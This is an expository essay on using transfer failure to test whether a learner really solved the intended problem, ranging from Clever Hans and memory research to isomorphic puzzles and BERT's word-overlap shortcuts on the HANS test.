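# Does success on a problem show that the intended problem was solved? Transfer failure as a test

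## What a correct answer leaves open

Transfer is the use of something learned on one problem to solve another, or to learn the other faster. Teachers rely on it when they set exam questions that the class has not seen before. Psychologists have studied it for over a century, and researchers who train animals or computer programs use it to find out what the training has produced. Correct answers alone do not show what someone has learned. A pupil who understands long division and a pupil who copied the answers from the back of the book hand in the same homework, but usually only the first can solve a new problem. A transfer failure occurs when a learner solves the first problem but does not do as well as expected on a second that the intended method would also solve. Often this is because the learner never had the method, but that conclusion rests on more assumptions than the homework example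 suggests.

### A memory for digits

Digit span is the longest list of random digits that a person can repeat in order after one hearing. Most adults can repeat about seven, and the limit is similar for many other kinds of material. Psychologists have therefore used digit span to measure short-term memory, the small store that holds a telephone number between hearing and dialling it. To find out whether practice could raise digit span, K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, recruited Steve Faloon and planned to test him for a couple of weeks. Ericsson recalls him in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as an entirely typical undergraduate. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which the three published together, reports that Faloon's span rose from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

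Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, describe how Faloon did it. An experimenter read out digits at one per second. The next list was one digit longer if Faloon repeated the list correctly and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. After each trial he said what had gone through his mind. For four days he rehearsed the sound of the digits, as nearly everyone does, and on the fourth he explained that he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped by four standard deviations. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to hear the digits as running times. The group 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He could now remember one familiar time and recover four digits from it. He later added ages for groups that cannot be times, so that 896 became a very old man of 89.6, and he worked out a scheme for keeping the groups in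 order.

Faloon's scores alone were consistent with practice having enlarged his short-term memory more than tenfold. Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by reading him consonants. After three months of digit practice, his consonant span was around six (another passage of their report says about seven), which is typical of an untrained adult. A larger short-term memory should have held more of any material, including consonants, whereas knowing many running times would not help him remember consonants. The result therefore counts against a larger short-term memory and fits the use of running times well.

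The consonant test, which showed only what Faloon's skill was not, wasn't the only evidence. On day 42 Chase and Ericsson gave him lists in which no group of digits could be a running time, and his average span fell from 15.9 to 12.7. On day 47 they gave him lists made up entirely of running times, and it rose from 15.3 to 19.5. These two sessions came much closer to showing that his skill depended on grouping digits as running times.

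The runner was only one person, but *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports on two more young adults with average spans, who learned to recall lists of 80 to 90 digits through a training programme based on Chase and Ericsson's theory. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, tested whether training increases capacity in a larger group. Twenty adults practised digit span on a tablet computer for 20 sessions and improved by 18%. Their scores on letters rose from 331 to 404, compared with 320 to 333 in a group that had practised remembering positions on the screen, but the statistical evidence was too weak to distinguish a small benefit from none. There was also no clear transfer to digits read aloud instead of shown, although either a larger store or a trick for coding digits should have helped there. Norris and colleagues suggest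 that participants had adapted to the details of the practised task. A failure to transfer can therefore be evidence against one explanation without showing that the most obvious alternative is correct.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten believed he had taught his horse, Hans, to read, do sums and tell the date. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 experts under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. Hans answered questions from strangers as well as from von Osten.

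In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports that he first changed the conditions so that nobody present knew the answer. When only the horse could see the numeral on a card, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner had seen the card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both, and he got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the tests knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31 right.

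Next Pfungst fitted large blinders so that Hans could hear the questioner but not see him. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly. In 56 trials in which he did see the questioner despite the blinders, 89% of his answers were correct, so discomfort from the blinders did not cause the failures. Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly, which prompted Hans to start tapping. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head involuntarily jerked up a little, and Hans stopped.

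A horse that starts tapping when the questioner leans forward and stops when the questioner's head jerks will give the right number for any question in arithmetic, music or the calendar, as long as the questioner knows the answer and stands in view. The horse seemed to know so many subjects, which had greatly impressed people, because its questioners knew them.

### The inference and its terms

Both cases involve a gap between performance, what a learner is seen to do, and competence, the ability the test is meant to reveal. Inferring competence from performance requires the following argument.

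1. The learner has answered correctly on the cases tried.
2. So the learner has the intended solution, meaning the method or knowledge that the tester takes success to show.
3. So the learner will also answer correctly on the cases not tried.

Here, a problem is a set of cases and a rule that determines the right answer to each. Addition is a problem, and 68 + 57 is one of its cases. A shortcut gives the same answers as the intended solution on the cases tried, but not on all the intended cases. Hans had a shortcut for addition, which failed when no one in the yard knew the answer.

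The word "shortcut" fits Faloon less well, because he did nothing wrong. His method for repeating digits beat everyone else's. It counts as a shortcut only if the tester was using digits as a convenient sample of a wider problem, holding any kind of list in short-term memory. Whether a method is a shortcut therefore depends on which problem the tester meant, and a tester who has not decided that cannot say whether the learner took one.

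The argument's weak point is the step from the first line to the second. The intended solution would explain the right answers, but so would other things. The third line can also be true when the second is false. If every later questioner had known the answers and stood in plain sight, Hans would have kept "adding" correctly.

### How many rules fit the same answers

The philosopher Saul Kripke constructed an example that shows how wide the gap is. It comes from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and concerns a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke imagines a sceptic who claims that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus". Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition, writing ⊕ for quus:

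x ⊕ y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57  
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done is correct under both addition and quus, but the answer to 68 + 57 is 125 under addition and 5 under quus.

The choice of 57 is arbitrary. Suppose that the largest number a learner has ever handled is N. For every whole number k above N, there is a version of quus that gives the sum when both numbers are below k and gives 5 otherwise. All these versions agree with the learner's whole record, but no two are the same function. If two versions have thresholds j and k, with j smaller than k, then for j + j the first gives 5 and the second gives 2j, which is even and so cannot be 5. Infinitely many rules therefore fit any finite record. Asking for 68 + 57 and hearing 125 eliminates every version with a threshold of 68 or lower, but none with a higher threshold. Since no tester can try every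 case, some versions will always remain.

Kripke's problem is more radical than a tester's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that his sceptic grants complete knowledge of the speaker's mind and past behaviour but denies that any fact about them makes "plus" mean addition. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, considers the issues as unresolved as when Kripke raised them. A tester can stay out of that dispute, because nobody doubts that there was a fact about how Hans arrived at his taps, and the difficulty was finding out what it was.

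Two of the replies to Kripke are still useful to a tester. One appeals to dispositions. It holds that the speaker meant addition because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked, and a transfer test is a way of asking. Kripke's rejoinder, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too large for anyone to have a disposition to add them, and a quus can be defined that differs from addition only for those numbers. The other reply is that addition is the simpler rule or, in a version by James Shaw that Verheggen summarises, the most regular way of continuing the sums already done. That preference seems sensible when the choice is between plus and quus, but it would have served Pfungst badly, because stopping when a man's head moves is a much simpler rule than arithmetic and one a horse can easily follow.

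Nelson Goodman's older example, "grue", shows the same difficulty in ordinary prediction rather than arithmetic. An object is grue if it is green before some specified time t and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined before t and found green fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the two statements imply different colors after t. The difficulty arises here even though no one is following a rule or using a word whose meaning is in doubt. Since all the observations come from before t and the hypotheses differ only about what happens after it, examining ten thousand more emeralds before t would not help.

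The same holds for less contrived rival explanations. Hans's admirers had seen the horse answer many questions correctly, but nearly always when the questioner knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him. More demonstrations of that kind would have added nothing. Pfungst learned more from a few dozen trials because he varied a condition that the earlier demonstrations had kept fixed.

### Why testers turn to transfer

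Choosing what to vary requires distinguishing a problem's surface features from its underlying structure. Surface features are the wording, objects and format, which can change without changing what solves the problem. Underlying structure is the set of relations among the problem's parts that determines the solution. In a standard experiment described by Redington and Chater, people study strings of letters generated by hidden rules about which letter may follow which, and can then sort new strings by whether they obey the rules. If the experimenter swaps all the letters for different ones between study and test, the surface changes but the pattern of succession, which is the structure, stays the same. People still sort better than chance, so they retain some knowledge of the pattern.

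A transfer test keeps the structure that the intended solution needs and changes something a shortcut might depend on. Ideally, it includes a diagnostic case, where the intended solution and a specified shortcut give different answers. The test does not require examining the learner's internal workings, so it can be used with a horse, which cannot describe its method, and with people who describe theirs incorrectly.

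Failure also has a logical advantage over success. If a larger store would have let Faloon repeat longer lists of letters, his failure to do so shows that his store had not grown. His longer lists of digits don't show that it had grown, however long they became, because his digit span could have risen for another reason. People still commit the fallacy of inferring a larger capacity from a longer span. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* reports that training on complex memory tasks raised digit span from 8.11 to 8.61, and takes this as a sign that the training had affected storage capacity. Over the same period the untrained group's span rose from 7.72 to 8.07, and Faloon had already shown that digit span can rise a long way with no change in capacity.

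Even a test designed to expose a shortcut may fail to do so. Before Pfungst had large blinders he used small ones, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as unseen, and by that count the horse managed more than half his answers without seeing the questioner. In a calendar test, Hans named the weekday correctly for 4 dates out of 14, but his keeper was standing by and turned out to know those four. Faloon adapted his method when he was given lists that contained no running times. He turned 564 into a mile in 6:04, making a mental note of the conversion, and regrouped the longer lists until some times appeared. His span therefore fell by less than it would have if he had kept to his old code.

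Even in its valid form, the argument from failure can reach a false conclusion, because its first premise can be false. The second problem may not have the same underlying structure as the first (the clearest case of sameness is an isomorph, whose states and moves match the original's one to one under a different description). The learner may have the solution and not see that it applies, or may be unable to carry it out under the new conditions. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested one such premise in *Transfer of training in alphabet arithmetic*. Some psychologists hold that adults do sums like 4 + 3 by very fast counting. Earlier experiments had found that practice on some sums did not speed up others, which is evidence against counting only if practice at counting carries over to unpractised problems. To check whether it does, the study used a task that people do by counting, stepping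 through the alphabet from B to work out B + 5.

An older experiment on the same task, by Logan and Klapp, shows how a failure can mislead us about competence. Campbell and colleagues report that practice cut the extra time participants needed for each additional letter to 45 milliseconds, although reciting the alphabet took them 115 milliseconds a letter. At that speed they could hardly still have been counting, and they had likely memorized the answers. When the experimenters switched them to the half of the alphabet they had not studied, little of the gain carried over. This transfer failure is good evidence about what the practice had taught them, but it would be poor evidence that they could not count through the alphabet.

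## What makes two problems the same

A transfer test depends on the claim that its two problems share an underlying structure. For some pairs of problems, a tester can prove this. In 1969, the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described a game called Number Scrabble. Two players take turns picking from nine cards numbered 1 to 9, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins.

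Suppose Ann opens with 5 and Ben answers with 1. Ann takes 8 and now needs a 2, so Ben takes it. Ann then takes 4. With 5 and 4 she needs a 6, and with 8 and 4 she needs a 3. Ben can take only one of those, so Ann wins.

Now lay the cards out in a square:

8 1 6  
3 5 7  
4 9 2

Each row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and as the University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen* points out, no other set of three cards does. Picking a card is the same as marking a square, and collecting a winning three is the same as completing a line, so Number Scrabble is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) without the board. In the game above, Ann took the centre and Ben took the middle of the top row. Ann then took the top left corner, Ben blocked the diagonal at the bottom right, and Ann took the bottom left corner, which threatened both the left column and the other diagonal.

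Someone who has never seen the square can find it by counting. Four of the eight winning threes contain 5, which can go with 1 and 9, 2 and 8, 3 and 7, or 4 and 6. The other four are 2-9-4, 2-7-6, 4-3-8 and 6-1-8. Each even number appears in three winning threes, and each odd number other than 5 appears in two. On the board, the centre lies on four lines, each corner on three and each edge square on two. So 5 has to go in the centre and the even numbers in the corners. The winning threes then determine the rest of the square, except that it can be rotated or reflected.

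In isomorphs such as these two games, the one-to-one match between states and moves also pairs legal moves with legal moves, the start with the start, and wins with wins. A state of Number Scrabble consists of which cards each player holds and whose turn it is. Whatever follows from the rules of one isomorph also holds for the other. For example, in noughts and crosses, a player who answers a centre opening with an edge square loses to good play, while a corner is safe. Corners correspond to even numbers in Number Scrabble, so we can conclude without analysing that game separately that the safe answer to an opening 5 is an even number.

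The two games are not equally hard to play. Two marks in a line are easy to see on a board, but a Number Scrabble player has to keep adding up cards. Someone who never loses at noughts and crosses could easily lose to Ann at Number Scrabble. That would be a transfer failure between two problems with provably the same structure.

### Isomorphs that differ in difficulty

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, discs of different sizes sit on three pegs. The solver moves one disc at a time from the top of a pile and may never put a disc on a smaller one. Three discs can be arranged in 27 ways. In the 1970s John Hayes and Herbert Simon disguised this puzzle as stories about three monsters, each of which has to end up with a globe of its own size. In the Monster Move version, the monsters pass globes to one another. In Monster Change, each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size.

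The stories don't look much like the original, or like each other, but their rules match line by line.

| | Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | A disc | A globe | A monster, when its globe changes size |
| Where it can be | On one of three pegs | With one of three monsters | At one of three globe sizes |
| When two share a place | Only the smaller disc may move | Only the larger globe may move | Only the larger monster's globe may change |
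| Forbidden move | Onto a peg with a smaller disc | To a monster holding a larger globe | To the size of a larger monster's globe |

Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) report in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* that people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change problems as Monster Move problems. When Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of isomorphs in 1985, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with pegs and discs. All the isomorphs have the same shortest solution length and the same number of choices at each step, so neither could explain the differences in time.

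They attributed the difference in difficulty to memory load. Before making a move, the solver has to check that it is legal, and the versions differ in how much she must keep in mind while checking. Comparing two globes held by one monster is quick, but comparing globes held by different monsters is slower because she has to remember the size of one. In Monster Change, she must first imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it with another. When the experimenters flashed up single moves and asked whether each was legal, people took longer the more things they had to imagine.

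These delays were too short to produce a sixteenfold difference by themselves. Records of people's moves showed that most solvers spent a long time making slow moves that left them no closer to the goal, then finished quickly in the last minute or so, whichever version they had. During this final run, their pauses followed a pattern, long-short and then long-short-short, as if they were planning two moves at a time. Kotovsky and his colleagues inferred that checking the rules had at first taken up so much memory that people couldn't plan even two moves ahead. Once practice had made the rules easy to apply, they could plan, and they soon finished. A harder version mainly lengthened the stage before planning became possible.

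Kotovsky and Kushmerick also built a computer model of this process, with a working memory limit of about five items. When the rules, imagined objects, their locations and current subgoals together exceeded that limit, an item could drop out. They chose the limit to fit their human data, so the model's agreement with people is weaker evidence than the timings. They also mention an alternative explanation of the two stages by the psychologist John Anderson. It is based on the relative effort of different search methods and doesn't require planning to have been nearly impossible.

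The difficulty of an isomorph also depends on the equipment. *Thinking With a Mouse* describes an experiment in which people who could move the pieces directly on a screen solved a Monster Change problem in half the time that others needed with paper and pencil, under the same rules. If a tester gives someone the Tower of Hanoi and then an isomorph on paper, the same solution fits both, but a person who has the solution may still not finish in the time allowed.

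### When the match runs one way

Some problems share a structure without matching one to one. In Missionaries and Cannibals, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. Cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank with any missionaries. In Jealous Husbands, three married couples have to cross in the same kind of boat, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there.

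Jealous Husbands becomes Missionaries and Cannibals if we treat each husband as a missionary and each wife as a cannibal and ignore who is married to whom. Every legal state remains legal in the new puzzle, because if wives outnumbered husbands on a bank with at least one husband, some wife would be there with another man and without her own husband, which Jealous Husbands forbids. However, several states of Jealous Husbands turn into one state of Missionaries and Cannibals. For example, sending one missionary and one cannibal across is a single opening move, but it corresponds to nine possible pairs of a husband and a wife, of which only the three married pairs may cross.

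Mathematicians call a map like this a homomorphism. It preserves the legal moves but may merge states that are distinct in the original problem. A solution to Jealous Husbands becomes a solution to Missionaries and Cannibals if the solver ignores who is married to whom. To convert a Missionaries and Cannibals solution back, she has to work out which husband or wife should make each crossing.

In 1974, Reed, Ernst and Banerji tested transfer between the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle and the Jealous Husbands puzzle, measuring solution times, numbers of moves and illegal moves. *Transfer in Problem Solving* (Fiszman, 1977) describes their three experiments. In the first, half the participants began with each puzzle, and nobody told them that the two were related. There was no significant transfer in either direction. In the second, people solved the same puzzle twice and did better the second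 time, so they had learned something from one attempt. In the third, the experimenters explained how the puzzles were related. Solving Jealous Husbands first then helped with Missionaries and Cannibals, but not the other way round.

Transfer in the third experiment went in the direction we would expect from the map, but Jealous Husbands is also the harder puzzle, and practice on a harder puzzle might help more for other reasons. The experiment can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of difficulty. An older study that Fiszman describes has the same limitation. In 1936 Cook found that people transferred what they had learned from Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more discs to puzzles with fewer, but not from fewer to more. Ignoring the largest disc turns any four-disc solution into a roundabout three-disc solution, so here too the harder puzzle is the more detailed one.

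The map also doesn't show that people store a solution as a list of moves that they can translate. Reed and colleagues' participants improved little even though the two puzzles have many moves in common. Fiszman took this as a sign that any transfer happens at a higher level than single moves. A study by Thomas, also from 1974, used the fact that the second half of Missionaries and Cannibals is a mirror image of the first. People who had practised only the second half then solved the first half in fewer moves than beginners did, but they were no better at the second half when they reached it again. On their first attempt at the second half, they had also done better than people who had just solved the first half. Fiszman suggests that similar positions may have interfered, because they call for different moves in the two halves.

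### Equivalent only for exact answers

Computer scientists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a procedure that turns any case of one problem into a case of another, so that an answer to the second gives an answer to the first. It can connect problems about different things, such as timetables and maps, and it does not have to match their states one to one.

A standard example uses graphs, which consist of points and lines that join some of them. The points could be junctions in a building, and the lines corridors. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, so guards at those junctions could watch every corridor. An independent set is a set of points with no line between any two of them. The two problems are to find the smallest vertex cover and to find the largest independent set.

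Finding a smallest vertex cover of a graph and finding a largest independent set are the same problem. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, and an independent set is a set of points with no line between any two of them. Every line has an end in a set exactly when no line joins two points outside it, so a set is a cover exactly when the points outside it are independent. In a graph with n points, a smallest cover of k points therefore leaves a largest independent set of n − k points. Anyone who can solve one problem exactly can solve the other by taking the points left over.

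For large graphs, though, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the smallest cover, so people often settle for an approximate answer. One fast method picks any uncovered line, adds both its ends to the cover, and repeats until every line is covered. The lines it picks never share an end, and every cover must include at least one end of each, so the result is never more than twice the size of the smallest cover.

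If a graph has 1,000 points and its smallest cover has 490, its largest independent set has 510. The fast method may return a cover of 980 points, which is twice the minimum and so within its guarantee. Removing those points leaves an independent set of only 20, less than 4% of the largest possible. Removing a smallest cover always leaves a largest independent set, but removing a cover that is merely within the guarantee can leave a very small one. Another fast method is unlikely to solve this, because complexity theorists have proved that none can guarantee any fixed fraction of the largest independent set unless P = NP. That would mean, roughly, that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which few computer scientists believe.

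Vertex cover and independent set are therefore the same problem if the answer must be exact, but not if an answer within a factor of two is good enough. A student who has learned the fast method for finding approximate covers would do respectably on a test about covers and could fail badly on independent sets. A tester who overlooked that the proof of equivalence guarantees transfer only for exact solutions might wrongly conclude that she had never learned the method properly.

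### The same information and the same method

Simon wanted to know why a change of notation can make a problem easier without adding anything to it. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, he calls two representations informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other without loss. They are computationally equivalent if people or machines can also draw the same inferences from each with about the same work.

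His example is a rectangle ABCD with AB twice as long as BC. A line EF joins the midpoints of the two long sides, and another joins A to C. The problem is to determine whether the two lines meet inside the rectangle. One could prove that they do from axioms of geometry, give the corners coordinates and solve two equations, or make a drawing and look. Each of these representations contains the information needed to construct the others, but for most people the drawing is by far the easiest to use.

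*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) applied the distinction to problems on paper. One problem describes three pulleys, two weights and some ropes in a few sentences, and everyone Larkin and Simon watched responded by drawing the arrangement. A list of sentences scatters the facts about each pulley, so the reader has to search for them, while a diagram puts them in one place. They also point out that someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones will have great trouble with Russian in Roman letters, because the transcription keeps the information but puts it in a form the reader hasn't learned to recognize.

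Whether two notations are computationally equivalent therefore depends on who is using them and for what. A diagram helps only people who know how to draw inferences from it, which may be why, as physics teachers complain, students "refuse to draw diagrams." Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, imagines a university that switches from filing student records by number to filing them by name. Either system can be converted into the other, so both contain the same information. Finding a student who has forgotten her number is much faster under the new system, but adding a new student is easier under the old one, so which system is better depends on the task. Waszek concludes that Simon's approach compares representations only together with a particular way of using them. In a transfer test, then, a new format may be harmless for one learner and a serious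 obstacle for another who knows the same material.

Another distinction applies to solvers, not problems. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they always give the same answer to the same question, and strongly equivalent if they also reach it by the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. If one child works out 6 × 4 by adding four sixes and another remembers that it is 24, they are weakly equivalent on that problem. Comparing answers, however many, cannot distinguish weakly equivalent solvers, including trained neural networks that compute the same function in different ways.

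Response times and errors can sometimes show which method a learner used. Logan and Klapp's participants, for example, became too fast to be still counting through the alphabet. A shortcut is easier to detect than an unusual method that is always right, because the shortcut gives a wrong answer to some case that the tester meant to include. If the method is right on every case, the tester has to decide whether it matters. It matters to a teacher who wants pupils to be able to explain long division, but not to a shopkeeper who wants the right change.

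### Sameness by degrees

Most pairs of tasks are neither isomorphs nor entirely unrelated. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and found that they improved much less at estimating larger areas or other shapes. They proposed that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two contain identical elements. On this theory, sameness comes in degrees, but the theory has little content until someone specifies what an element is.

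Singley and Anderson (1989), in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, compared tasks by the production rules they require. A production rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is at its start, press this key". They taught people three computer text editors in different orders and, according to the National Academies, wrote a set of 107 rules that could simulate editing in all three. The predicted transfer from one editor to another depends on the proportion of the second editor's rules that the first has already taught, so sameness in this sense can be greater in one direction than in the other. If the second editor needs 50 rules and the first has taught 30 of them, 60% of the learning is already done. If the first editor has only those 30 rules, someone who learns the second editor first has nothing left to learn for the first.

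The National Academies warn that this theory becomes circular if researchers look at how much transfer occurred and then decide which elements the tasks must have shared. They also warn that naming the elements in advance is harder than it sounds, because tasks that seem to share a good deal sometimes show little transfer. Fiszman, for example, picked out two strategies that she considered essential to the Tower of Hanoi, working backwards from the goal and dividing the problem into subgoals. She had students practise on other problems that used one or both strategies, and told them that the strategies would help. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi than students without that practice. Her results don't show whether she was wrong about what the puzzles shared or the students failed to learn the strategies from so few examples.

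Even knowledge of a single subject can split into different elements depending on how it is used. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes experiments with the programming language LISP in which some participants practised reading code and working out its result, and others practised writing code to produce a given result. Both groups used the same facts about the language, but each was much better at what it had practised. This is expected if the elements are production rules, since a rule for getting from code to result has a different condition and action from a rule for getting from result to code. A later study found the same asymmetry but also some transfer between reading and writing, so either people learned more than the rules or the two skills share smaller parts. Later modellers have divided the rules into smaller pieces that many tasks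 can share, and their predictions fit the transfer between text editors better than the original predictions did.

### Wason's cards and the drinking age

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether two versions of a reasoning task are the same problem. Peter Wason introduced the task in 1966. People see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

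The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the K or the 4 could break it. Typically about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose E and 4.

Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students in Florida a version about a bar, where the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of the four cards stood for a drinker, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides read beer, coke, 22 and 16. About 73% of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None of them solved a version with letters and numbers.

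The obvious map pairs beer with the vowel, coke with the consonant, 22 with the even number and 16 with the odd one. Both rules have the form "if P then Q", and the right choice in both is P and not-Q. Anyone who accepts this map will attribute the large gap in performance to the content. Griggs and Cox thought that the bar setting helped students remember people breaking the law. Leda Cosmides (1989) proposed instead that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting its requirement.

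Cosmides tested her proposal with rules that nobody could remember from experience. In one story, a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. When the story presented cassava as a privilege for tattooed men, about three quarters of participants chose correctly. When a comparable unfamiliar rule merely described people's habits, only about a fifth did. This is strong evidence against the idea that people need to remember actual offenders. She then reversed the rule to "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." The logically correct choice was now to check the man with a tattoo and the man not eating cassava. About 70% of participants instead chose the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, the two who might be cheating. This suggests that most people who solve such problems are not applying the logic of "if".

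Other researchers, including the philosopher Jerry Fodor and, separately, Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen, reject the map and argue that the two versions set different tasks. With the letters and numbers, the rule may be false and the cards are evidence about it. In the bar, the rule stays in force whatever anyone drinks, and the task is to find who is breaking it. This difference affects what a sensible person would do. If there is an odd number behind the E, the rule is false and there is no need to turn the 7. But if the beer drinker turns out to be under the age limit, you still need to check what the 16-year-old is drinking.

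An experiment by Cheng and Holyoak (1985) gives this view some support. They used a rule with almost no content, requiring anyone taking action A to first satisfy precondition P. About 61% of participants chose correctly, compared with 19% on a version with ordinary cards. The difference might be because the first rule was one for people to obey, and it is hard to explain by memories of a bar or a tempting benefit. But Jackson and Griggs (1990) found that the advantage depended on details of the wording, such as whether the cards stated explicitly that someone had not taken the action.

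Both sides accept that the correct choices follow the same pattern in the two problems, but they disagree about whether finding out if a rule is true is the same goal as finding out who has broken it. This matters because isomorphs, by definition, must have matching goals as well as matching moves. If the goals match, a student who picks out the right drinkers and then turns over the 4 instead of the 7 has failed to transfer a solution. Otherwise, her mistake with the cards is no evidence that she misunderstood the rule about beer.

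## How a learner can succeed by solving a different problem

Hans passed von Osten's tests because they had the same flaw as the lessons. In both, he could always see a man who knew the answer. A computer program that learns from examples can also pass its tests because they share a flaw with those examples.

Many such programs are neural networks. A network's answers depend on a large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training changes a little at a time until the answers match those supplied with the examples. Many settings of the weights would produce matching answers. Some implement the intended solution and others a shortcut, but training checks only the answers, so it cannot distinguish the two where their answers agree. It tends to end at whichever setting is easy to reach from the starting point. Researchers then test the network on examples held back from the same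 collection. A shortcut that worked on the training examples will usually work on these too, so the network scores about the same with either solution.

### Word overlap instead of grammar

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) traced this process in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." Programs learned the task from MNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs of sentences, each with an answer. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, was among the best of its time and got about 84% of the test pairs right.

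A program can answer the example about the judge and the actor correctly without using grammar, by saying yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The same rule gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge."

McCoy and colleagues found that the rule applies to 2,419 of MNLI's training pairs and is right for 2,158 of them, or 89%. In 133 of the other 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A program can handle these with another crude rule, that a missing "not" means contradiction. Only the remaining 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 of the training pairs, show that word order matters.

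The test pairs come from the same source, so they contain few counterexamples too. One set that researchers use for testing has 9,815 pairs. If it has the same proportions as the training set, the overlap rule gives the wrong answer for six or seven of them. A program that replaced the rule with an analysis of grammar would then raise its score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a test called HANS, which contains 30,000 pairs. The overlap rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the answer yes for every pair, but yes is correct for only half of them. They tested four programs, including BERT. All four were nearly always right when the correct answer was yes. When it was no, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge."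 If BERT had merely been unable to interpret these sentences, it would probably have been right more often. A score near zero means that it consistently answered yes, as the rule predicts.

Other explanations were possible. The sentences might have been too hard, but three linguists averaged 97%, and people recruited online averaged 76% and did equally well whether the answer was yes or no. BERT might have been unable to tell subjects from objects, but another researcher had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues then retrained the programs with 30,000 extra pairs like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set. BERT did very well on HANS after this, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. So it could learn to handle these sentences without lowering its MNLI score, but training on MNLI alone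 had done little to teach it to. The one program that ignored word order still failed where order mattered, and its MNLI score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

Even the retrained BERT sometimes picked up a new shortcut. In one experiment, the answer was no for every passive sentence in the extra pairs. BERT then got 0% on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", probably because it had learned to answer no to any passive.

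### One hundred copies of BERT

In a follow-up study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every copy began with the same BERT weights and saw the same examples. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the random initial weights of a small final layer that chooses the answer. The table gives the scores for MNLI and for four kinds of HANS pairs where the overlap rule is wrong.

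| Test | Example | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mixed sentences | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 66.2 | 19 |
| Phrase after the subject | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors / The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Two objects | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists / The presidents saw the tourists | 12 | 72 | 45 |
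| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers / The senators helped the managers | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The copies had almost the same MNLI scores, yet one answered every swapped pair wrongly and another got about two thirds right. The 2019 study of HANS had tested only one BERT, which scored 0% on swapped pairs. With a different random start, that BERT might have scored much higher. A transfer test on one trained network is therefore evidence about that network, but only weak evidence about others of the same design.

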